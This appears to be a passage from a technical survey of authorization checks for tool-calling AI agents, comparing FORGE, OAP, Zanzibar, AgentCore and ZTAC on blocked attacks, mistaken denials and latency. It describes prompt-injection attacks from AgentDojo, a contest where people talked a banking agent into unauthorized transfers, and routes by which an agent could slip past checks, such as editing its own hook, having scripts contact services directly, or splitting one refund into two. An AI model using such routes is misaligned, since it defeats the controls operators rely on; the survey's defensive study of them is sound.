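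Most of the lost tasks were in runs with a denial. Each policy had 485 runs without an attack. The FIDES policy denied a call in 287 of them, and the agent completed only 10 of those tasks. The provenance policy denied a call in 151, and the agent completed 36 of those tasks. In the runs without a denial, the agent completed 76% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 80% under the provenance policy, close to the 83.7% it achieved without FORGE.

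Agents recovered from denials far more often on tau2-Bench, where the denied calls were usually wrong for the task. In AgentDojo's runs without an attack, many of the denied calls were probably necessary. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website. A policy that accepts addresses only from the user or the organization's records must deny the invitation, even though the user sent the agent to that page.

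More precise rules can recover some of these tasks, but they are harder to write. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it. FORGE's provenance policy finds the largest file in the listing and allows the deletion only if the agent chose the same one. With this rule alone, the agent could list the files again after the deletion and delete the new largest file too. A second rule therefore denies the deletion if any listing the agent has read has a different largest file.

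Translation errors can also make a policy less precise. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's rules into Datalog five times, then ran each version five times on each of three tasks. Success ranged from 67% to 100%, while their handwritten policy reached 100%. The main error was to require a reason covered by travel insurance for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on the insurance. They had checked the translations against recorded decisions, but none of these was a cancellation that should have gone ahead, so a rule that denied every cancellation looked correct.

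AgentDojo's scoring slightly overstates how many attacks got past FORGE. For one Slack attack, it counts an attempted call as a success even if FORGE blocks it. Without these cases, the attack success rate was 0.3% under the FIDES policy and 0.2% under the provenance policy. In all the remaining successful attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, which required no tool call. Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks count blocked requests, executed violations and wrongly rejected plans separately.

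The tool filter is a strong alternative to both policies. In the FORGE study, it allowed 2.2 percentage points more attacks than the provenance policy but completed 11 points more tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs and found 6.5% attack success with no loss of benign utility. The paper concludes that a list of tools chosen by a language model provides much of the benefit.

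However, such a list does not restrict a call's arguments. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *ToolFence* (2026) found that permissions naming only the tool let through 89% of unauthorized calls. Its finer permissions, which also restrict arguments, reduced benign utility only from 41.67% to 39.58%.

### The time cost of a denied call

Denials also account for much of the extra running time. The clearest example is MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. Its agents consult the drug labels published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to require a supervisor's approval before an agent could query the FDA's database.

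Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs. With FORGE, they attempted another 40, and each time FORGE blocked the query, the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 30 runs reached the correct answer. The mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and the mean cost of using the model rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

The extra 7.9 seconds per run is about 3 seconds per denial. The median check in the airline tests took 0.72 milliseconds, about 4,000 times less. A denial takes this long because the agent has to call its model again to read the explanation, request approval and repeat the query. The policy added to the delay by limiting each approval to one session, since every hand-off to the agent that queries the FDA started a new session.

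The table compares denials and running times across FORGE's experiments. The last row describes a small test in which a GPT-4.1-mini agent summarized documents and emailed the summaries. FORGE's toxic-flow rule stopped all five attacks, while an instruction not to leak data stopped none.

| Experiment | Denials | Mean time, without and with FORGE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-Bench, retail | in 10% of runs | 63.8 → 63.6 s | none |
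| tau2-Bench, airline | in 11% of runs | 67.1 → 70.7 s | 5% |
| MALADE | 40 in 15 runs | 59.4 → 67.3 s | 13% |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | in 33% of runs | 5.93 → 7.70 s | 30% |
| AgentDojo, FIDES policy | in 58% of runs | 5.93 → 10.18 s | 72% |
| Document summaries | 6 in 10 runs | 5.3 → 11.1 s | 109% |

Evaluating the rules explains almost none of the increase in running time in the airline tests. FORGE's recorded airline sessions contained about eight checks each, which would add about 6 milliseconds in total, but the mean run took 3.6 seconds longer. Some of this increase may be ordinary variation in the models' response times, because GPT-5.2's retail runs were 2.6 seconds shorter with FORGE. The median running time rose by less than 7% on both parts of tau2-Bench.

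On AgentDojo, the provenance policy increased the mean running time by 30% but the median by about 6%. The median rose less because two-thirds of the runs had no denial. If all the extra time came from the runs with denials, each of them took about 5 seconds longer. The FIDES policy ran on the same engine and added more than twice as much to the mean running time. This suggests that a developer can save more time by preventing mistaken denials than by speeding up the engine.

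The AGENTCAP and OAP studies report the time per decision but not the running time of whole tasks. Even OAP's check, at 53 milliseconds, takes less than a fiftieth of the time that a denial added in MALADE.

### OAP's contest with human attackers

Uchibeke tested OAP against human attackers instead of fixed attack texts, in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. The contest had five levels, and Uchibeke compares the first with the last.

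At the first level, the policy allowed almost any transfer, so the model was the main defense. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts, the model never requested a transfer. At the last level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, even when participants persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate.

The first result is useful evidence that people can talk a model into misusing a payment tool. The second is weaker evidence for the policy, because Uchibeke describes the last level as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit". A policy that allows no transfers stops every theft, but it also stops every legitimate payment, and the contest did not measure legitimate payments. Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed.

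*SudoBench* (2026) gives an agent pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. The agent passes only if it makes the call for the authorized request and not for the other, so a policy that refuses everything scores zero. A policy engine cannot fix some of the failures on authorized requests, because it can block a wrong call but cannot make a call that the model failed to request.

### Policies, models and attackers outside the tests

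The experimenters wrote most of these policies and could see the benchmark's tasks when they did. AGENTCAP's policies, for example, draw on descriptions of the same user tasks used to test them. A company's customers will make requests that nobody described in advance, so its agents may lose more than the three to seven tasks AGENTCAP lost on AgentDojo.

Less suitable rules can interfere with most ordinary work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied its rules to recorded AgentDojo runs and flagged 19 of 25 harmless banking runs. Testing on recordings may overstate the interference, because a recorded agent cannot respond to a denial by trying something else.

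Many of the AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are not all safer without a defense. Undefended, Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 6.8% in Shi and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5.4 had a rate of 33.23% in the AGENTCAP study. Progent reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5%. In AgentDojo's first tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

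Some newer experiments use AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) describes as having longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. With such instructions, a rule that treats all outside text as untrusted will block some legitimate work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tests its authorization system, SARA, on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and does not count a blocked call as a successful attack.

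Few of the studies test attackers who adapt to the defense. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add such attacks, because it is easy to build a defense that stops only a fixed set of attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work, so AGENTCAP's 0% applies only to the attacks in the two benchmarks. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on users who approve too much, and report that Progent still substantially reduced attack success.

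An attacker who knows the policy can look for harmful actions that it allows. One of AgentDojo's fixed attacks happened to request such an action, telling the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates of the user's own trip. The user had set a maximum price, but FORGE's provenance policy had no rule to check it and allowed three of these bookings.

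## Authorization services in production

Google's Zanzibar is the best-documented authorization service in everyday use. It predates tool-calling agents, so its record covers heavy traffic from ordinary applications rather than agents. Operators of newer services built for agents, such as Amazon's, have published much less about them.

### Zanzibar's record

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes a service that checks permissions for Google Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and other products. The service stored more than two trillion access relationships, with full copies in over 30 locations. Its 10,000 servers answered more than 10 million queries a second. In one week of December 2018, permission checks peaked at 4.2 million a second and changes to permissions at 25,000 a second.

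For about 99% of checks, permission data from ten seconds earlier was fresh enough, and a nearby data center usually had it. These are the highest times for such checks during that week:

| Share of checks finished | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 ms |
| 95% | 11 ms |
| 99% | 20 ms |
| 99.9% | 93 ms |

Pang and colleagues also report a p95 below 10 milliseconds over three years, which presumably smooths out short peaks like the 11 milliseconds here. They measured all these times at Zanzibar's servers, so network time between the application and the service is not included.

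Availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which means less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. An application that gets no answer has to refuse access, so an outage would stop every agent that depends on the service. However, Google counts a check as successful if it is answered within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds if it needs very recent data, so a four-second refund check would not lower the availability figure.

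When one Zanzibar server passes a check to another, the receiving server finds the answer in its cache only 10% of the time. In another 12% of cases, an identical check is already in progress and the two share the answer. Caching mainly protects Zanzibar against sudden demand for one popular record. It helped far more in the dataspace test, probably because one program kept checking the same agreement.

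### Tokens that exclude outdated answers

Caching can also keep a withdrawn right in force, as it did in the dataspace test. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's readers and then asks Charlie to add a confidential paragraph. A server with old permission data could let Bob read the new paragraph. Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a zookie, which encodes a time.

1. When Charlie saves the paragraph, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar always uses the latest data for this kind of check.
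2. Zanzibar returns a zookie with a time later than Bob's removal, and the application stores it with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its check.
4. Zanzibar may use any copy of the permission data that is at least as recent as the zookie. Every such copy includes Bob's removal, so Zanzibar refuses.

An old cached "allow" can't restore Bob's access, because each cache entry includes the time of the data used to compute it. An entry from before the removal is older than the zookie, so the server can't use it. Zanzibar rounds check times up, for example to the next multiple of one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share an entry without using older data than they require.

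The zookie guarantees only that the permissions are at least as recent as the content. If Charlie adds nothing, the document's zookie still dates from before Bob's removal, and Bob may briefly be able to read the old version. An application that needs the removal to take effect at once can send the zookie it received when it removed Bob.

A refund changes data, so it is more like Charlie's edit than Bob's attempt to read. Its authorization check would need the latest permissions, and checks on very recent data are slower because they often involve a data center in another region. The 3-millisecond median is therefore a better guide for an agent looking up an order than for one issuing a refund.

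### Cedar in front of tool calls

AgentCore is Amazon's set of services for running agents. Its policy service entered preview on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026. The service works at a gateway between agents and their remote tools. Once an operator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks any call that no Cedar policy permits.

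For each call, the engine receives the tool's name, its arguments and the claims in the caller's signed login token. As AWS points out, the model can't alter a claim such as the customer's tier, but it does supply the arguments, so the policies have to limit those arguments. In AWS's examples, the resource in a request is the gateway, not an order, so the earlier card policy, which reads the card from the order's record, would have to be changed to work there.

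When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also uses Cedar to leave out any that the policies would deny whatever the arguments. According to AWS, an operator can test a policy on real traffic by having the gateway log its decisions without enforcing them, so a refund that the policy denies still goes through in that mode.

Since June 2026, policies have also been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails, a set of content filters (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

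AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists these limits:

| Limit | Default | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and tool listings, per gateway and per account | 200 a second | yes |
| Policies per engine | 1,000 | no |
| Size of one policy | 10 KB | no |
| Combined size of all policies for one resource | 200 KB | no |
| Size of the schema generated from the tools | 400 KB | no |
| New policies | 5 a second | no |

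These limits rule out a separate permit for each of 10,000 sub-agents. Even with 1,000 permits for one resource, each could average only about 200 bytes, roughly the length of the sub-agent policy shown earlier. The shop could instead put the order number in each sub-agent's token and write one policy that compares it with the one in the call.

AWS's developer guide and list of quotas don't include the time each authorization decision takes. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), AWS promised checks "without slowing down", but a customer can't plan a time budget from that.

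### Three places for the check

The Cedar add-on from Strands Agents runs inside the agent's process. Before each tool call, it gives Cedar the arguments, the current hour and the call count. If the developer's code can't identify the principal, the add-on denies the call. The check needs no network connection, but it covers only calls made through the toolkit. If a permitted tool runs scripts, a script could contact a payment service directly, and the add-on wouldn't check that request. Harmful code in the same process might also change the add-on or its counter.

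*A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates a hook in the loop of OpenClaw, an agent framework. Before running a tool, the modified loop pauses and sends the proposed call to a separate Cedar service. If Cedar denies the call, the model receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what the policy would allow. Running Cedar as a separate service makes it harder for a compromised agent to alter the policies. However, the hook is still part of the agent's software, so an agent that can edit that software or start a tool another way can avoid the check.

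A gateway such as AgentCore's is harder to bypass if the payment service accepts requests only from the gateway. The gateway can't check tools that run on the agent's own machine, such as a shell or a file editor, because calls to them don't pass through it.

| Placement | Example | Information available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Strands | arguments, call count, any details the developer adds | direct connections made by a script, changes to the add-on itself |
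| Hook in the agent loop | OpenClaw demonstration | the proposed call and its context in the loop | tools started outside the loop, effects hidden inside a tool |
| Gateway | AgentCore Policy | arguments and token claims | local tools, direct routes to a service, the email behind a request |

Surapani and colleagues recommend enforcing authorization in several places. A sandbox around the agent can block the direct connections that a gateway misses, but it can't determine whether the user's task justifies a particular email or refund, so the gateway or the payment service still has to check that.

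### Toolkits without a check by default

A developer who adds no enforcement point may get no check on a call's values at all, as the audit of three toolkits by Mellafe Zuvic showed. The audit examined fixed versions of their public code and found these differences:

| Toolkit | Checks by default | Treatment of the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | the tool exists, and the input usually has the right format | runs the tool with them |
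| LlamaIndex | the tool exists | passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | the action is on a fixed list, and the key permits it | forwards the amount, currency and customer |

LangChain lets developers attach functions that observe each call, but the functions' return values can't block it. The audit covered only three toolkits and did not examine Stripe's remote tool server, which may make further checks.

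Mellafe Zuvic also tested the ScopeGate engine as a remedy. It denied all 48 prepared attacks, which included misspelled tool names and account numbers with invisible characters. In another test, an attacking model had 40 tries and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls. This is modest evidence that explanations like those in the OpenClaw demonstration don't necessarily help an attacker.

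The evidence on mistaken denials is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test, but an engine that wrongly denied a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP uses OAuth for authorization. An authorization server issues a short-lived token that is valid for only one tool server (WorkOS, *What is MCP authorization?*, 2026).

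The token lists scopes, which are broad permissions such as "may issue refunds". The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that a server send the agent's software a list of the scopes it requires. A scope this broad doesn't determine whether the agent may refund $480 on order 5120, so the tool server or a gateway has to decide that using rules from outside the protocol.

Limits can also disappear when software turns a detailed policy into a scope. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a general permission to send mail.

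The July version also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to link several calls now issues an identifier, which the agent's software passes back as an ordinary tool argument. An agent that can choose this identifier could reset a refund limit that depends on it, as with Dogwood's session identifier. Counting refunds by the identity in the signed token avoids this problem.

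### The object checked and the object used

An enforcement point can approve one object while the tool acts on another. Suppose a policy lets a coding agent read `notes.txt` but not the shop's password file. If `notes.txt` is a link to the password file, a policy check that looks only at the name will allow the request, and the operating system will open the password file. Checking where the link leads is not enough if another program can change the link after the check but before the file is opened. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

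Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, presents Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system that closes this gap for coding agents on macOS. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read the project's files, start programs or use the network. For each of these actions, it has to send a signed request to a separate program called the broker. The broker handles a request to read a file in these steps:

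1. It follows every link in the requested path to find the actual file, and records the number that the operating system uses to identify that file.
2. It applies the policy to the actual file instead of the requested name.
3. It opens the file by going through the resolved path one folder at a time, and stops if it meets a link.
4. It compares the number of the opened file with the recorded one, and returns an error if they differ.

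In the example, the broker would apply the rule for the password file in step 2. If another program swapped the file after that, step 3 or 4 would fail. A person's approval also applies only to the file the broker found, and only once. Programs that the broker starts for the agent run in a sandbox generated from the same policy, because a script could otherwise open files without going through the broker. Zhou and Zhang note in their survey that such systems cover routes that a check inside an agent framework may miss.

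Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks. Of these, 66 succeeded when the only defense was a list of permitted tools, and 56 succeeded when a typical sandbox for commands was added. Two succeeded against ZTAC, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address. ZTAC held another 14 for a person to review, so their outcome depends on the reviewer.

The protection makes agents less useful. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, but only four of seven longer workflows. A request that did nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds to pass through the broker, and ZTAC added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the running time of the programs Commey measured. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, and found eight flaws in ZTAC while building it. Seven were confusions between names and objects, which suggests that this mistake is easy to make even for someone looking for it.

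Payments can have the same gap. After the engine compares the card in a call with the card on the order, another agent may change the order before the payment service reads it again. To prevent this, the enforcement point can send the payment service the card the engine checked, or it can send the order's version number so that the payment service can refuse if the order has changed.

Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the payment service doesn't reply in time, the shop can't tell whether the customer received the money. A retry with the same identifier lets the service recognize a duplicate, and ScopeGate can deny refunds that have no identifier. But an agent may respond to the delay by replacing one $50 refund with two of $25, which the service would treat as new requests.

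### Production figures and laboratory times

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that AgentCore records each decision in the customer's own logs, so a customer can count its denials. AWS's documentation gives no latency percentiles for policy checks and no rate of mistaken denials across customers. Google's paper gives the percentiles but not the rate. Omitting the rate is a serious gap for agents, because a denial in the MALADE experiment added about three seconds, far more than any of the checks.

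Production times can't be compared directly with laboratory ones. Zanzibar's median of 3 milliseconds is 600 times Cedar's 0.005 milliseconds in the file-sharing test, but Cedar had all its data in memory on one machine, with the group memberships already prepared. Zanzibar may divide a check among several servers and read from a database distributed around the world. A single read from that database took a median of 0.5 milliseconds, 100 times as long as Cedar's whole decision.

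Leopard, Zanzibar's index of nested groups, does work similar to that in the laboratory tests. Zanzibar keeps the index mostly in memory, and its median latency was below 0.15 milliseconds, with a p99 below 1 millisecond. This suggests that much of the difference in latency between Zanzibar and Cedar comes from storage and communication rather than the decision logic.

Pang and colleagues measured live traffic because caches and shared answers affect response times so strongly that an artificial mix of requests would give misleading results. Live traffic also includes enough requests to measure rare delays. One check in a thousand took 93 milliseconds or more at the week's peak, about 31 times the median. A test with 100 requests, such as UPA's, would probably include no delay that rare.

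The measurements also begin and end in different places. Zanzibar's times cover only its own servers, while an AgentCore customer who times a tool call from the agent includes the network, the gateway and the tool. To find how long the policy check takes, the customer would have to time the same calls with and without a policy engine attached.

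## How long a check may take

There is no agreed standard for how long an authorization check may delay a tool call. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the relevant standards as of August 2026 and found no standard pattern even for enforcing policies at runtime. Operators therefore have to calculate a time limit from how fast their own agents act.

The few published figures each apply to a particular setting. Open Policy Agent's guide suggests about 1 millisecond for an ordinary web service. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, companies that build agents can connect an outside security system that approves or blocks each tool call and must answer within 1,000 milliseconds. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, recommends that a check take no longer than roughly a tool call, and always less time than a call to the model.

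### The budget formula

Suppose a task makes *n* tool calls in sequence and would take a time *T* without checks. If each check takes *c* on average, the checks slow the task down by

*s* = *n* × *c* / *T*

Let *m* be the average model time per call and *t* the average tool time. Then *T* = *n* × (*m* + *t*), and the formula becomes

*s* = *c* / (*m* + *t*)

The slowdown depends only on how long a check takes relative to the time from one call to the next. The number of calls cancels out, because a task with twice as many calls also has twice as much other work.

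*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured model and tool times in about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median time per step was 4.9 seconds for the model and 0.1 seconds for the tools. Most steps contain one tool call, so 5 seconds per call is a reasonable round figure.

Some agents instead write a program that makes the calls, for example to look up 200 orders. The model doesn't run between these calls, so *m* is zero and each call takes only the 0.1 seconds of tool time. Without checks, the 200 calls would take 20 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds if the model ran between them.

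| Average time per check | Added by 200 checks | Slowdown with a model step before each call | Slowdown in a program without model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 0.04 s | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 5 ms | 1 s | 0.1% | 5% |
| 53 ms | 10.6 s | 1.1% | 53% |
| 300 ms | 60 s | 6% | 300% |

The 0.2-millisecond row is close to FORGE's median at the monitor, and the 53-millisecond row is OAP's median. If an operator accepts a slowdown of 1%, an arbitrary choice, a check may take 50 milliseconds in the first case but only 1 millisecond in the second. If the program's calls took 10 milliseconds each, the limit would fall to 0.1 milliseconds.

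*SARC*'s rule works well for the first kind of agent, because a check as long as the 0.1-second tool call would slow the agent down by 2%. The rule is too loose for the program, because the same check would double its running time.

Few requests lead to two hundred calls. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request led to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, and 99% of requests needed no more than 113 calls. OAP's check would add about 0.6 seconds to the average request, or 0.2%. The software around Codex's tools already adds more to a typical call than OAP's check would. The median call took 0.13 seconds beyond the tool's own running time, for things like starting a shell and obtaining approval.

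The medians give a cautious budget because the averages are much higher, at 11.5 seconds per step for the model and 16.8 for the tools. Calls longer than a minute make up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time.

Studies disagree on whether the model or the tools take more time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time, and *JS<sup>2</sup>* (2026) found 60% to 99.9%. In the ten applications that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined, tools and other components took most of the time. The split matters little here because the formula adds the two times. Faster models would matter more, since a 1% budget would shrink from 50 milliseconds to 6 if the model needed only half a second per step.

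### Slow checks

The time per check in the formula must be the average, because a few slow checks barely change the median. If 198 of 200 checks take 5 milliseconds each and the other two take 2 seconds each, the total is about 5 seconds. Multiplying the median by 200 would give only 1 second.

A long task will probably include at least one slow check. If slow checks occur independently, the chance that at least one of 200 checks exceeds the p99 is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. When calls run one after another, each slow check adds only its own delay. But if a program sends 200 calls at once and waits for all of them, the slowest check determines the delay. With Zanzibar's check times, the program would have an 87% chance of waiting at least 20 milliseconds and an 18% chance of waiting at least 93 milliseconds, although the median check took 3 milliseconds. In practice, slow checks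 often occur together, for example during a network fault, so fewer tasks would have any, but those tasks would have several.

The enforcement point also needs a time limit and a rule for checks that exceed it. By default, a Copilot Studio agent runs the tool if the connected security system doesn't answer within a second, according to Microsoft's setup guide for a preview version. Administrators can choose to block the request instead. With this default, if one check in 1,000 missed the limit, 18% of tasks with 200 calls would include at least one unchecked call. An attacker who could overload the security system could raise that share. For authorization, a missing answer should therefore count as a denial.

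### Many agents at once

A service also has to handle the combined load. If 10,000 agents each make two calls a second, the policy engine must make 20,000 decisions a second. The average number of checks in progress is the rate multiplied by the time per check:

| Average time per check | Checks in progress at 20,000 a second |
|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 4 |
| 5 ms | 100 |
| 53 ms | 1,060 |
| 300 ms | 6,000 |

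If the checks keep a processor busy the whole time, the operator needs at least one processor core for each check running at once. If they mostly wait for other services, the operator only needs to keep a request open for each one, which is much cheaper.

Two calls a second is a high rate for agents that run the model before each call. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' data, 10,000 working agents would need only about 420 decisions a second. Programs without model steps easily reach two calls a second. If each call took 0.1 seconds, 2,000 such programs would make 20,000 calls a second.

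FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second in a replay test, which would barely cover this load. AgentCore's default quota of 200 calls a second would cover only 100 agents making two calls a second each. Uchibeke has not yet tested OAP at 10,000 decisions a second.

An engine also needs spare capacity, because requests arrive unevenly and have to queue. In a standard model with one server and random arrivals, a check that needs 5 milliseconds of work takes 10 milliseconds on average, including the wait, when the server is busy half the time, and 50 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time.

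### Why some checks take hundreds of milliseconds

Surapani and colleagues warn that policy reasoning "may require tens to hundreds of milliseconds" and could make checking every call a bottleneck. They give no measurement or source for this figure. They list five things the engine has to reason about: the scope of the task, the validity of the delegation chain, the narrowing of authority, the origin of the arguments and the timing. Other researchers have measured similar work:

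| Reasoning | Closest measurement | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Cedar's decision in the file-sharing test | 0.005 ms |
| Delegation chain and narrowing | AGENTCAP's verification of a three-level chain | 0.15 ms |
| Origin of arguments | FORGE's check of the run's history, timed from the agent | 0.72 ms |
| Timing and revocation | two record lookups and a rule check in the dataspace test | 19.25 ms |

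The first three rows add up to less than 1 millisecond. Reported speeds for rule evaluation in newer systems are similar. *AgentWall* (2026), which checks agents' actions on a user's own computer, averaged 0.198 milliseconds over only a few test calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports decisions in single-digit microseconds. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim for the reasoning itself, at least with policies like those tested.

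A complete check can still take as long as Surapani and colleagues say, because it includes more than reasoning. *Faramesh* (2026) divides a check into converting the call to a standard form, evaluating the rules and storing a record of the decision. Many checks also have to fetch data and cross a network. The waiting can come from several of these steps:

- Fetching current records took most of the 19.25 milliseconds in the dataspace test.
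- Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, according to the *Five-Plane* paper, and a live check of the security of the agent's device takes tens to hundreds.
- Comparing two policies with a solver takes about 75 milliseconds, though only at a hand-off or after a policy change.
- A language model that screens the call takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, by Uchibeke's estimate.

The time needed to store the record depends on what counts as stored. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports decisions in 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds, including two encrypted database writes. Writes this fast probably reach memory first and the disk later, so a crash in between could lose records, as with OAP's delayed logging.

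Switching to a faster policy language would save an operator less than a millisecond per call, while moving the engine next to the agent or fetching fewer records could save tens of milliseconds. The *Five-Plane* paper recommends placing the engine beside the agent for this reason.

### Remembered answers

An engine can save the answer to a check and reuse it. If 90% of checks use a saved answer and take 0.2 milliseconds, while the rest take 19.25 milliseconds, the average falls to 2.1 milliseconds. The p99 hardly changes, because one check in ten still has no saved answer. Lowering the p99 would require saved answers for more than 99% of checks.

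Surapani and colleagues suggest saving decisions for known combinations of agent, tool and scope. For a refund, this combination is too coarse. If the engine saved "allow" for the sub-agent and the refund tool after the $35 refund, the same answer would also allow $480. A saved answer is safe only under two conditions:

- The engine uses it only for requests that match in every detail the rules examine, including the amount and the card.
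- It expires as soon as any of the underlying facts changes, such as the agent's authority, the tool's definition or the time window.

The second condition excludes rules that count earlier calls, because each refund changes the count. The condition also requires prompt notice of revocations. Saving results that rarely change is safer. For example, the engine can verify a token's signature once and then, for each new call, check only the token's expiry, its revocation status and the call itself.

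### A fast path and a slow path

Risky calls may deserve a more thorough check than harmless ones. If 95% of calls get a quick check of 0.2 milliseconds and 5% get a thorough one of 300 milliseconds, the average is about 15 milliseconds. At that average, 200 checks add about 3 seconds, compared with 60 seconds if every check were thorough.

A fast path is safe only if it never allows a call that the slow path would deny. The enforcement point therefore can't skip the check for calls that seem harmless, and it should send any call it doesn't recognize to the slow path. The fast path also has to record what it allows, because rules about the agent's earlier actions depend on those records.

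Language models have difficulty sorting calls by risk reliably. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a model that labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The software saves the labels, so the model runs once per tool rather than once per call. In simulations of a complete ban on one kind of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. The model also never examined a call's arguments, so it couldn't distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 one. A fixed rule, such as "all refunds above $50 take the slow path", avoids these errors.

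Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker could also exhaust the slow path by making an agent produce many borderline calls. At 20,000 calls a second, the slow path in this example normally has 300 checks in progress, but it would have 6,000 if every call took it. Limiting each agent's slow checks would make the hijacked agent wait without delaying the others.

### Checking during preparation

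The enforcement point can also start the check while other software prepares the call, for example by opening a connection to the payment service. If preparation takes 20 milliseconds and the check takes 53, the check adds 33 milliseconds to the wait.

The preparation must have no outside effect, and the software must be able to discard it after a denial. Opening a connection to a known payment service meets these conditions, but fetching a web address that the model chose does not. A hijacked agent could put a customer's name in the address, and the attacker's server would receive it before the engine could deny the call. The final call must also be identical to the one the engine checked.

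This method doesn't help much with a program in which each call depends on the previous call's result, because the call's arguments are unknown until then. Such a program needs a fast engine on the same machine.

### Screening by a model and approval by a person

Some questions, such as whether an email reveals a medical condition, are hard to express as rules. A model or a person can judge them, but far more slowly:

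| Check | Time for one | Time for 200 in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule evaluation on the same machine | 0.2 ms | 0.04 s |
| Screening by a small model | 50–200 ms | 10–40 s |
| Second step by a model as slow as the agent's | 4.9 s | 16 minutes |
| Approval by a person who is already watching | 7.9 s | 26 minutes |

*SARC* advises against asking a second model during a run, because this can double the time each step takes and the second model's answers can vary like those of the model it is supposed to control. It suggests training a small, deterministic classifier for the question beforehand instead. A full model step would also take longer than Copilot Studio's one-second limit, so under the default setting the tool would run before the model had answered.

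The figures for how long a person takes come from the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds on average. In another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. This group had 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time, averaging 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds per decision.

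Approval was also unreliable. Participants blocked only 59.6% of the excessive actions when they decided on every action, and 53.9% when the model decided on some. A third group could set standing rules, but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. The actions were imaginary, so people may take more care with their own money.

People who are not watching take longer to respond. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of the gaps lasted more than 20 minutes. These gaps include time spent reading and thinking, so they are only a rough guide to how long a person would take to answer a request for approval.

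A team of reviewers can also become overloaded. If each of 10,000 agents requests one approval an hour and each review takes 8 seconds, about 22 people would have to review requests without a pause. *SARC* calculates the wait for a reviewer with the same kind of queueing model as for a server. With one reviewer working at that speed, the average wait is 72 seconds when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and about 13 minutes at 99%. In *SARC*'s example, the system denies a purchase order of €50,000 or more if a manager doesn't approve it within ten minutes.

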